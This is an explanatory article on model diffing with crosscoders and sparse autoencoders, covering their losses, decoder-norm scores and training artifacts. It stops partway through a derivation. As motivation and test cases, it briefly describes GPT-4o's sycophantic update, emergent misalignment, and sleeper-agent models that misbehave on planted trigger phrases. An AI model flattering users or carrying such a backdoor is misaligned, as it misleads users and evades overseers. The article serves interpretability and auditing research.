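# Crosscoders and sparse-dictionary diffing of base and fine-tuned language models

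## Comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing is the study of how two neural networks differ, usually one language model before and after fine-tuning. Some methods compare only the text the two models write. Others compare the models' activations, which are the numbers they compute while producing that text. The crosscoder, introduced by researchers at Anthropic in October 2024, is one of these. It describes both models' activations with a single list of learned directions, so that researchers can look for directions only one model uses. The hope is that if fine-tuning has given a model an unwanted habit, the habit might show up as one of these directions even if nobody had thought to test for it.

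### Base models and chat models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A chat model is a base model fine-tuned to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

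OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses from people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can measure correctness, safety or whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

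### Activations and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For every token the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. The update, which Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, is a plain sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

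The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already there. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is the activation that most of the methods below use as input. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that appears often in this research, the activation has 2,304 numbers. Chat tuning changes the network's weights but normally not its shape, so the base and chat versions both produce 2,304 numbers for the same token at the same layer. Researchers can therefore subtract one list from the other, but the result is hard to interpret.

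A single neuron, which is one number in a layer, is often hard to label because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts rather than only to, say, the word "blue". The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is possible because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

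Dictionary methods rely on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and on the assumption that every feature is a direction in activation space. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own. They also list counterexamples to the assumption that every feature is a direction.

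### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers train it on the activations from one place in one model. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c

W, b and c are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the list is a latent, with a strength zᵢ that varies from token to token and a fixed decoder vector dᵢ. Latents far outnumber dimensions. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with 65,536 latents and allowed 100 to be active on any token. Researchers usually name a latent by reading the passages where it is strongest.

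The standard training loss has two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared distance penalises reconstruction error. The sum of strengths is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. The L1 penalty stands in for the number of active latents, which does not change when a strength changes slightly and so provides no useful gradient for training. Standard SAEs also fix the length of each decoder vector at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors to match, without increasing sparsity.

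Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4.1), and there are three latents with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let λ be 0.1 and ignore the constant c. The two latents along the axes can rebuild h exactly, with strengths 3 and 4.1, for a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71. The diagonal latent alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), which is slightly off, but the loss is only 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.51. Minimizing the loss therefore means using one latent that nearly fits instead of two that fit exactly. The penalty also lowers the diagonal latent's optimal strength from 5.08, the best fit, to 5.03, and this small reduction causes serious problems when two models are involved.

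Researchers usually use steering to test whether a model uses a latent's direction, since a clear label doesn't prove that it does. They add a multiple of the direction v to the activation while the model runs, turning h into h + αv, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. Such a change is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it doesn't explain the mechanism, and a direction that works on one sort of prompt can fail on another.

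Researchers often measure the size of such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities P and Q, it is the sum over all tokens x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. If the base model gives "Sorry" and "Sure" 50% each and the chat model gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model is about 0.37.

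### Why study the change

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole network. Fine-tuning typically uses far less compute than pretraining, which is where a model acquires its general knowledge, so its effects should be limited in scope. Many troubling behaviours also come from fine-tuning, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the authors worry that long reinforcement learning could reward deception. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) qualify this in a footnote to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, saying that base models can probably behave in these ways too, and that fine-tuning may mostly change how often they do so and what triggers it.

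Another advantage of a diff is that it doesn't require a list of behaviours to look for in advance. An evaluation measures only what its designers decided to measure. Dumas and colleagues open with a case where relying on evaluations went wrong, OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

OpenAI finished rolling the update out to ChatGPT on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that the model was "too sycophantic and annoying".

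The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's prepared evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

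Dumas and colleagues say that a diff would "maybe" have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which is about right. Outsiders cannot run the comparison because GPT-4o's weights are not public, and OpenAI's account mentions no comparison of the two versions' internals. Both versions were also chat models, so the differences between them may be subtler than those between a base model and a chat model. Sycophancy was foreseeable, and an ordinary test for it would have helped if it had been part of the launch process. The case is good evidence that a model can pass a broad set of tests and still have a serious fault they don't cover. It is weaker evidence for any particular remedy, since OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to a warning from its testers, and might have done the same with a list of changed latents.

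### From the Clarity team to the crosscoder

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) describes several earlier approaches to comparing neural networks. One turns each network's representation into a table of distances between data points and compares the tables. Another, model stitching, feeds the activations of one network into the later layers of another through a translation layer. A third, which began in 2017 with a method called SVCCA, scores the similarity of two representations by canonical correlation, a statistical technique for finding matching directions in two data sets. These methods measure the overall similarity of two networks well but are much less useful for finding out what has changed between them.

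As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, the idea of using diffs for model safety originated with OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, also co-wrote the 2024 note. The idea drew on software engineering, where programmers review a new version of a program by reading the lines that changed. An auditor might likewise concentrate on how a model differs from one already in use.

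Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), an early public description of model diffing, defines it as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts and suggests that an overseer could use it to follow a model through training. It also describes an "auditing game" from Olah's team, in which one researcher secretly modifies a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to identify the modification using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Olah also pitched diffing at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019. Shah and colleagues later posed a similar problem in terms of how changes to the training data affect what a model learns.

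A diff of this kind needs a unit that both versions share and that a person can read, like a line of code. Sparse autoencoders supplied a candidate, and the crosscoder note of October 2024 extended them from one model to two. The note presents this work as preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting.

### How much fine-tuning reuses

Diffing is most useful if fine-tuning makes a modest number of changes and leaves the rest of the model largely as it was. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) checks this by training an SAE on a base model and applying it, unaltered, to the chat model. The test replaces the chat model's middle-layer activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the prediction loss was 1.70 normally, 1.78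 with an SAE trained on the chat model itself, and 1.80 with the base model's SAE. Removing the activation altogether raised the loss to 10.37, so the gap between the two SAEs is tiny by comparison, although the base model's SAE needed more active latents to reach its score.

The result held for a small Qwen model but not for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. It also excludes a few extremely large activations, under 1% of the total and mostly at the start of a text, which the transferred SAEs reconstructed badly. For Mistral, training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed this, compared with 800 million to train a new one.

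Galichin and colleagues repeated the exercise on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, at three depths each. Switching from pretraining-style text to chat text while keeping the base model raised the share of variance that the SAE failed to explain by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model then added another 2 to 3%, a smaller effect than the change of text.

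Kissane and colleagues had argued that an SAE trained on the base model also works on the chat model because the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues disagree, based on tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). These made up roughly 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the base SAE still captured much of what was particular to the chat model, but the sets of latents active for the two models overlapped by only 10 to 50%. They interpret this as fine-tuning keeping the old features but changing when they activate, which they call feature drift.

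Their test case was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a single direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse a harmful request. Galichin and colleagues took the 64 base-SAE latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and combined them to approximate that direction. Removing the combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Removing a combination of 64 latents picked by their activity in the base model lowered it only to about 70%. The two sets shared five latents. Chat tuning seems to have repurposed existing directions. However, the first combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it leaves a good part of that direction unexplained.

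Fine-tuning for reasoning has similar effects. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that supervised fine-tuning repurposed reasoning features the base model already had and suppressed some others.

From these results, it is fair to conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features, but not that it adds no new ones. Reconstruction scores are averages over many thousands of tokens, so a new feature active once in a hundred thousand tokens would barely change them, even though a safety auditor would want to find it. A large dictionary can also approximate a new direction by combining old ones. Minder and colleagues reviewed the earlier studies and judged that conclusive evidence for the reuse hypothesis "remains elusive".

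If the important changes from fine-tuning are old features appearing in new contexts, one can apply a single base-model SAE to both models and find the latents that are active in only one of them on the same prompt. If fine-tuning creates new features, the dictionary has to learn from the fine-tuned model as well. Lindsey and colleagues, who took the second approach, suspected that it would do better as fine-tuning compute grows relative to pretraining compute.

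## How one dictionary is learned for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with two inputs and two outputs. Researchers run the same text through the base model and the chat model and record both models' activations at the same layer for every token. Each training example is a pair of vectors, the base model's activation h and the chat model's activation h′. Below, a prime marks the chat model's version of a quantity.

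Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web pages and chat logs. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, or 32 for each of the 2,304 numbers in an activation. Recording the activations took about eight hours per model on one data-centre GPU, and training took about ten hours.

If one model's activations are larger overall, its errors will be larger too, and training will concentrate on that model. Researchers rescale the activations to prevent this. *crosscoder model diff replication*, the code that Kissane and colleagues used to repeat Anthropic's experiment on Gemma 2 2B, multiplies each model's activations by a constant so that their average length is 48, the square root of 2,304. It also leaves out the first token of every text to avoid the outliers there.

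The two models need not be versions of one another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares a Llama model with a Qwen model. Different model families split text into different tokens, so its training data consists of 100 million activation pairs from tokens that line up.

### From two activations to one list of strengths

The encoder has a separate weight matrix for each model, but it adds the two results together before applying ReLU:

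z = ReLU(Wh + W′h′ + b)

This gives a single list of strengths for the token, which both models share. The decoder then rebuilds each activation from that list, using a different set of vectors for each model:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c

ĥ′ = z₁d₁′ + z₂d₂′ + z₃d₃′ + … + c′

Latent 1 has the same strength z₁ in both models, but it contributes d₁ to the base model's activation and d₁′ to the chat model's.

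Suppose that, on some token, the base model's activation is h = (3, 4) and the chat model's is h′ = (3, 6). Latent 1 has the vector (0.6, 0.8) in both models. Latent 2 has the vector (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model. If latents 1 and 2 have strengths of 5 and 2, the base reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and the chat reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 6), so both are exact. A researcher would call latent 1 shared and latent 2 chat-only.

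The training loss in the original L1 version has an error term for each model and one penalty:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ[z₁(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₁′‖) + z₂(‖d₂‖ + ‖d₂′‖) + …]

A crosscoder must let the lengths of its decoder vectors vary, rather than fixing them at 1 as a standard SAE does, because researchers will later compare those lengths. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, so training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the strength and lengthening the vectors to compensate. In the example, latent 1 adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the penalty and latent 2 adds 2 × (0 + 1) = 2, for a total of 12 before multiplying by λ.

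For this token alone, a single latent with the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 1.2) would give the same reconstruction with a slightly lower sparsity penalty, about 11.7. But it would fit poorly on any token where latent 1's concept appeared without the chat model's addition, or the addition without the concept. A separate chat-only latent is worth the extra penalty only if the addition varies independently of the shared concept.

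### Why the penalty adds the two lengths separately

There is a more obvious way to write the penalty. If researchers stack the two activations into one vector of 4,608 numbers, the crosscoder becomes an ordinary SAE on the stacked vector. Each latent then has one long decoder vector, whose length is

√(‖d‖² + ‖d′‖²)

The crosscoder uses ‖d‖ + ‖d′‖ instead. The two designs have the same encoder and decoder and differ only in this term.

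The choice between the summed and joint penalties matters most when one of a latent's two vectors is short. Suppose the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1. Removing the base vector lowers the summed length by 0.1, from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the joint length by only 0.005, from 1.005 to 1. The summed penalty grows at a constant rate with the base vector's length. The joint penalty grows at a rate equal to the base vector's length divided by the joint length, which approaches zero as the base vector shrinks. The summed penalty therefore eliminates a base vector unless it reduces the base model's error enough to offset that constant rate, while the joint penalty can leave a small base vector in place because it adds almost nothing to the penalty.

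The joint penalty is also lower when the models share a latent. A latent with length 1 in both models adds 1.41 to the penalty per unit of strength, while two separate latents, one for each model, would add 2. With the summed penalty, the total is 2 in both cases.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, call the separate sum a key design choice and report that a joint norm does not produce latents exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues plotted the gradients of both penalties and found that the sum drives one of the vectors towards zero much faster. The joint norm, however, gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Lindsey and colleagues suggest it for work where model-specific latents don't matter, but they used the sum in all their experiments.

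The L1 penalty can push a latent's decoder vector for the base model towards zero even when the base model has the concept. L1 crosscoders therefore produce many latents that falsely appear to belong to only one model, so most later versions use BatchTopK instead.

The reconstruction terms push in the opposite direction, toward shared latents, because a latent that works in both models reduces two errors while taking up one place in the dictionary. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers each model's error by 0.6 has a total benefit of 1.2, so it beats a chat-only latent that lowers the chat model's error by 1.0. Since places are limited, some chat-only latents will be left out, even though a diff is meant to find them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that the problem should be worst after narrow fine-tuning, because the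 changes are then rare and small and barely affect the total error. Some later designs reserve part of the dictionary to counteract this.

### Comparing the lengths of the decoder vectors

Once the crosscoder is ready, researchers usually begin with the relative decoder norm, a score from 0 to 1 for each latent. Two formulas are in use under this name or something close to it:

sum form = ‖d′‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖)

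max form = ½ × [1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d‖, ‖d′‖)]

Both give 0 when the chat vector has no length, 0.5 when the two lengths are equal, and 1 when the base vector has no length. They differ everywhere else:

| Chat length | Base length | Sum form | Max form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.550 |

The max form spreads scores further from the middle than the sum form does, so the same cut-off can select different latents. To score at least 0.9, a latent's base vector can be at most 11% as long as its chat vector in the sum form, but up to 20% as long in the max form. A latent with a chat vector of length 1.0 and a base vector of length 0.15 therefore passes only in the max form, where it scores 0.925 rather than 0.870.

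Published cut-offs vary as well. Minder and colleagues use the max form and call latents base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6 and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. Kissane and colleagues' code uses the sum form and counts everything between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. The latent in the middle row of the table is shared under Kissane and colleagues' rule but gets no label under Minder and colleagues' rule, because its value lies between their ranges. About a fifth of the latents in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder have no label. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set stricter limits for exclusive latents, below 0.05 or above 0.95. Counts of "chat-only latents" from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

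Accounts also differ on where the formulas came from. Minder and colleagues credit the max form to a note by Lindsey and colleagues, while Kassem and colleagues credit the sum form to the same note. They also put the base model's length in the numerator, so in their version a score near 1 means base-only. Both forms are still used. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies the max form to two small networks, an ordinary one and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts.

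*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) measures each vector by the sum of the absolute values of its entries rather than by its ordinary length. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does the same for three models at once and corrects for their different widths. A latent that all three models use equally scores one third for each.

A score slightly off the middle doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning changed that particular latent. Minder and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had activations with larger norms than the base version, which shifted the scores of shared latents to the right as a group. Rescaling each model's activations before training should remove most of this shift.

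### Comparing their directions

For a latent with substantial length in both models, researchers also compare the directions of the two vectors, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. If one of the vectors has almost no length, its direction is mostly noise, so the cosine is not very informative.

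Two vectors belong to the same latent because they are useful on the same tokens. The loss does not require them to point in the same direction, so a high cosine suggests that both models represent the same concept in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found high alignment for almost all the shared latents. A few thousand of the shared latents, out of a dictionary of one million, had a very low or even negative cosine. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret low cosines similarly and found that such latents often fire on a single token in a specific context.

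This reading is plausible, but fine-tuning might instead rotate a whole group of directions while the later layers adjust to match, so that the vectors turn without affecting behaviour. The dictionary might also have paired two unrelated features that happen to occur on the same tokens. Steering each model with its own vector would be one way to check.

The cosine also depends on how researchers train the crosscoder. Minder and colleagues trained two on the same layer of the same pair of models. In the L1 version, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9, but in the BatchTopK version only 61% did. Fine-tuning can't explain that gap, since the models were the same. Starting values may matter too. Minder and colleagues start each latent with identical vectors for the two models, whereas the code from Kissane and colleagues starts them in independent random directions, which are nearly at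 right angles in 2,304 dimensions. A latent that rarely fires gets little training, so its cosine could stay high in the first set-up and low in the second.

### The limits of a shared strength

The encoder adds the two models' contributions together, so the strength of a latent doesn't show how much came from each model. The strength is 4 whether the base model contributes 4 and the chat model 0, or each contributes 2. A crosscoder can therefore show that two models share a concept without showing that one of them now uses it far more often.

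A related difficulty is that a chat-only latent can represent a direction the base model already has. Suppose both models have a direction for caution. The base model uses it in passages about medicine, and the chat model also uses it when a user asks for something harmful. The crosscoder may learn one shared latent for the medical passages and a chat-only latent for the harmful requests, with the same chat vector in each. The chat-only latent reflects a real difference in when the two models use the direction. Minder and colleagues list it as a significant limitation that the crosscoder has no mechanism for distinguishing a new feature from an old one that has started firing in new places.

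An obvious way to look at one model alone is to feed in its activation and leave the other input empty. Yu and colleagues show why this is unreliable when the models are similar. The sum inside the encoder can be rewritten as

Wh + W′h′ = ½(W + W′)(h + h′) + ½(W − W′)(h − h′)

If h and h′ are nearly equal, the last term is small whatever the value of W − W′, so training hardly affects W − W′ and leaves it close to its random starting values. When only h is supplied, however, the encoder computes Wh = ½(W + W′)h + ½(W − W′)h, and the term containing the nearly random matrix is no longer small. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the two activations differed by only 7 to 12% of their length, and the part of the result that training left undetermined was as large as the part it determined.

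The swap readout cancels out the unreliable matrix by putting the same activation, h, into both inputs, so the encoder computes (W + W′)h. Running it once with the activation from before training and once with the activation from after training gives two lists of strengths, which researchers can compare latent by latent.

Yu and colleagues used this to study on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Their crosscoders covered three models, so they kept the teacher's input fixed while swapping the student's. In one experiment, a latent that fires on the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, although the student's decoder vectors before and after training were almost identical. The relative decoder norm would not have shown this change. The tied crosscoder instead addresses the problem in the dictionary itself, by letting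 a latent have different strengths in the two models.

### Other dictionaries for the same comparison

*SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard tool for model diffing. Dumas and colleagues doubt that crosscoders should be the default and have tried several simpler dictionaries. These differ mainly in their training activations, which determine what changes they can detect.

The base-SAE comparison applies an SAE trained on the base model to both models and measures how strongly each latent activates in each one. This shows where the fine-tuned model uses old features in new contexts. However, the SAE has no latents for directions that exist only in the fine-tuned model, so these directions end up in the reconstruction error or as combinations of old latents that may be hard to recognize.

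OpenAI researchers used this comparison to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Dumas and colleagues tried a version of it on the chat model of Gemma 2 2B but couldn't interpret the latents it picked out. They suggest that the special tokens that mark turns in a chat may have interfered, that the two models may be too different, or that their SAE may have been too small or undertrained. They had also included chat data in the SAE's training text, while OpenAI used only pretraining text. OpenAI then kept only the latents with a strong causal effect on the behaviour being studied. Because the two attempts differed in so many ways, the failure is weak evidence against the method.

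In stage-wise diffing, researchers fine-tune the dictionary as well as the model. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) starts with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary data, then continues training it along two routes. One route introduces the fine-tuning data first and the fine-tuned model second, and the other reverses the order. Both end with the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data together.

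Each latent keeps its index throughout, so researchers can measure the cosine between its decoder vectors before and after a step. To find existing latents that changed because of the model and the data in combination, they look at the last step of each route. On one route, the SAE has already adapted to the new data, so any further rotation should come from the change of model. On the other, it has already adapted to the new model, so the rotation should come from the data. Latents that rotate a lot in both cases, with cosines below 0.7, are candidates for something the model learned from that data.

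The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, and two checkpoints of the same model. It also inherits its latents from the base dictionary, so anything new has to appear as a change to an old latent. The data can easily produce false positives, and Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific. They tested it on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. As a control, they kept the sleeper agent's training data but used an ordinary pretrained model in its place. Latents that responded to the planted phrases still rotated, even though that model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents fired on single words, and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour, but the rotation alone would not have revealed that they were false positives.

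A chat-SAE is an SAE trained only on the chat model's activations. Dumas and colleagues used latent scaling, a least-squares check of how strongly each latent is present in each model, to find chat-SAE latents for concepts that are weak or absent in the base model. A chat-SAE would not be expected to learn a feature that fine-tuning has erased, since the chat model's activations no longer contain it. It also tends to miss old features used in new contexts. In the caution example, it could represent both uses with one latent, and latent scaling would rate that latent as at least partly shared because the base model contains it in medical passages. A crosscoder can give the new use its own latent. The chat-SAE also has to describe everything the chat model represents, most of which fine-tuning probably did not change.

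The diff-SAE avoids this last problem by training only on the difference between the activations:

Δ = h′ − h

z = ReLU(WΔ + b)

Δ̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c

A diff-SAE is trained on the difference between the two models' activations on each token. Whatever is identical in both models cancels before training, so the whole dictionary can describe what changed. For the activations (3, 4) and (3, 6), the input is (0, 2). Dumas and colleagues measured how much of the behavioural difference each method captured, and the diff-SAE did better than the crosscoder and the chat-SAE.

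The subtraction also loses information. A difference of (0, 2) could mean that the chat model has a new feature with strength 2, that an old feature has gone from strength 3 to strength 5, or that fine-tuning removed a feature pointing the other way. To tell these apart, researchers have to go back to the original activations. The diff-SAE also needs two models with the same width and roughly the same arrangement of directions, or the subtraction is meaningless. Crosscoders don't have this requirement, and two of Yu and colleagues' crosscoders combined a student with 1,536 numbers per activation and a teacher with 3,584.

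A crosscoder does contain an implicit description of the difference. Subtracting its two reconstructions, and ignoring the constants, gives

ĥ′ − ĥ = z₁(d₁′ − d₁) + z₂(d₂′ − d₂) + z₃(d₃′ − d₃) + …

Shared latents also contribute to this sum. If a shared latent's two vectors point in the same direction but have lengths 1.0 and 0.9, it adds 5 to the difference at strength 50, as much as a chat-only latent of length 1 adds at strength 5. Researchers who inspect only the model-only latents will miss this contribution. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues adds an error term to training, the squared distance between the true Δ and the difference that the dictionary predicts. It leaves a designated group of shared latents out of that prediction, so the remaining latents have to account for the change.

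## Why the training objective can make shared features look model-specific

Under the L1 penalty, training can shrink a latent's decoder vector for the base model to zero even when the base model has the concept, so a zero-length vector doesn't show that the concept is missing. Dumas and colleagues ran into this problem when they followed Anthropic's procedure on Gemma 2 2B. Comparing decoder lengths gave them thousands of chat-only latents, but most of those they examined had no clear meaning and looked like noise.

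Minder and colleagues then found two faults in the L1 loss that would explain this. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty shrinks a latent's base decoder vector to zero even though the base model represents the concept. In Latent Decoupling, the dictionary uses two latents, one for each model, to represent a single shared concept. Both faults produce latents with a relative decoder norm near 0 or 1, so the norm alone can't distinguish them from latents that are truly model-specific.

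### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. A latent fires at strength 1 whenever the concept appears, so the length r of each decoder vector is also the concept's strength in that model's reconstruction. If the penalty weight is 0.4, each model contributes this much to the loss:

(s − r)² + 0.4r

Here, s is the concept's true strength. The derivative with respect to r is −2(s − r) + 0.4, which is zero when r = s − 0.2. The chat vector therefore has length 0.8 and the base vector has length 0. For the base model, leaving the concept out adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss, while representing it exactly adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The relative decoder norm is 1 in both the sum form and the max form, so the latent looks chat-only.

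In general, the penalty subtracts half its weight from each length, stopping at zero, so it hardly affects a strong concept but can eliminate a weak one. The example was lopsided to begin with, since lengths of 1.0 and 0.2 would score 0.83 in the sum form and 0.9 in the max form. But with a penalty weight of 1, even a concept with strengths of 1.0 and 0.5 would end up with lengths of 0.5 and 0.

A shared concept can be labelled chat-only even when its base vector has not shrunk to zero. At the original weight of 0.4, a concept with a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model gets vectors of length 0.8 and 0.1. Its max-form score rises from 0.85 to 0.94, above Minder and colleagues' cut-off of 0.9 for chat-only latents.

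Researchers already knew about this effect in ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, who introduced the Gated SAE in 2024, describe shrinkage as a systematic underestimation of feature activations. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant subtraction for a single model and compared it to Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty that selects variables and shrinks their coefficients. They also found that in Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers, the SAE's reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations at every layer but the last.

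Shrinkage mainly worsens reconstruction in a single-model SAE, but in a crosscoder it can also change whether a concept appears to belong to one model or both.

### Latent Decoupling

The second fault can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose it has strength 5 in each. One shared latent with decoder vectors of length 1 can represent it, at an L1 cost, before multiplying by the penalty weight, of

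5 × (1 + 1) = 10

A pair of latents can do the same job. One has a base vector of length 1 and no chat vector, the other has a chat vector of length 1 and no base vector, and both fire at strength 5. The reconstructions are identical, and so is the cost:

5 × (1 + 0) + 5 × (0 + 1) = 10

Replacing one shared latent with a pair of model-specific latents does not increase the loss, because the L1 penalty measures total strength rather than the number of active latents. This happens because the penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately. Using their joint length would give the shared latent a lower penalty than the pair.

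A tie doesn't explain why training would end up with the pair. Minder and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which the two models use a concept in overlapping but different contexts. Extending the earlier example, suppose both models use a direction for caution in medical passages, but the chat model also uses it for harmful requests and the base model also uses it for product warnings. An accurate dictionary would have three latents: a shared one for medicine, a chat-only one for harmful requests and a base-only one for product warnings.

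Suppose the base and chat models represent medicine with the same direction, while only the chat model represents harmful requests and only the base model represents product warnings. An L1 crosscoder could learn one latent for each of the three concepts, but it can achieve the same loss with two latents. A chat-only latent covers medicine and harmful requests, and a base-only latent covers medicine and product warnings. This saves a dictionary entry, which is useful when the dictionary size is limited. Although the chat-only label is correct for harmful requests, it is wrong for medicine because the base model uses the same direction.

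If this happens in practice, some chat-only latents should have a base-only twin that points in nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in their L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. They checked how often the twins fired strongly on the same tokens. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired together. Others overlapped substantially, as Latent Decoupling predicts.

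The pairs that never fire together reflect a real difference in when the two models use a direction, so they are not errors of this kind. The crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, so 109 twins can account for only a small part of any widespread decoupling. If decoupling is widespread, the base model's version must in most cases be spread over several latents, which a search for matching pairs can't detect.

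### Latent scaling

Latent scaling measures how much of a latent is present in each model without using the base model's decoder vector, which training may have shrunk. It adapts an idea from Wright and Sharkey, who repaired trained SAEs by fitting a multiplier for each latent without the sparsity penalty.

The method takes a latent's chat vector d′ and its strength z(t) on each token t. It then finds the multiple β of the latent that best matches some target activations y(t), by minimising

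Σ ‖β z(t) d′ − y(t)‖²

where the sum runs over all tokens. Expanding the square gives

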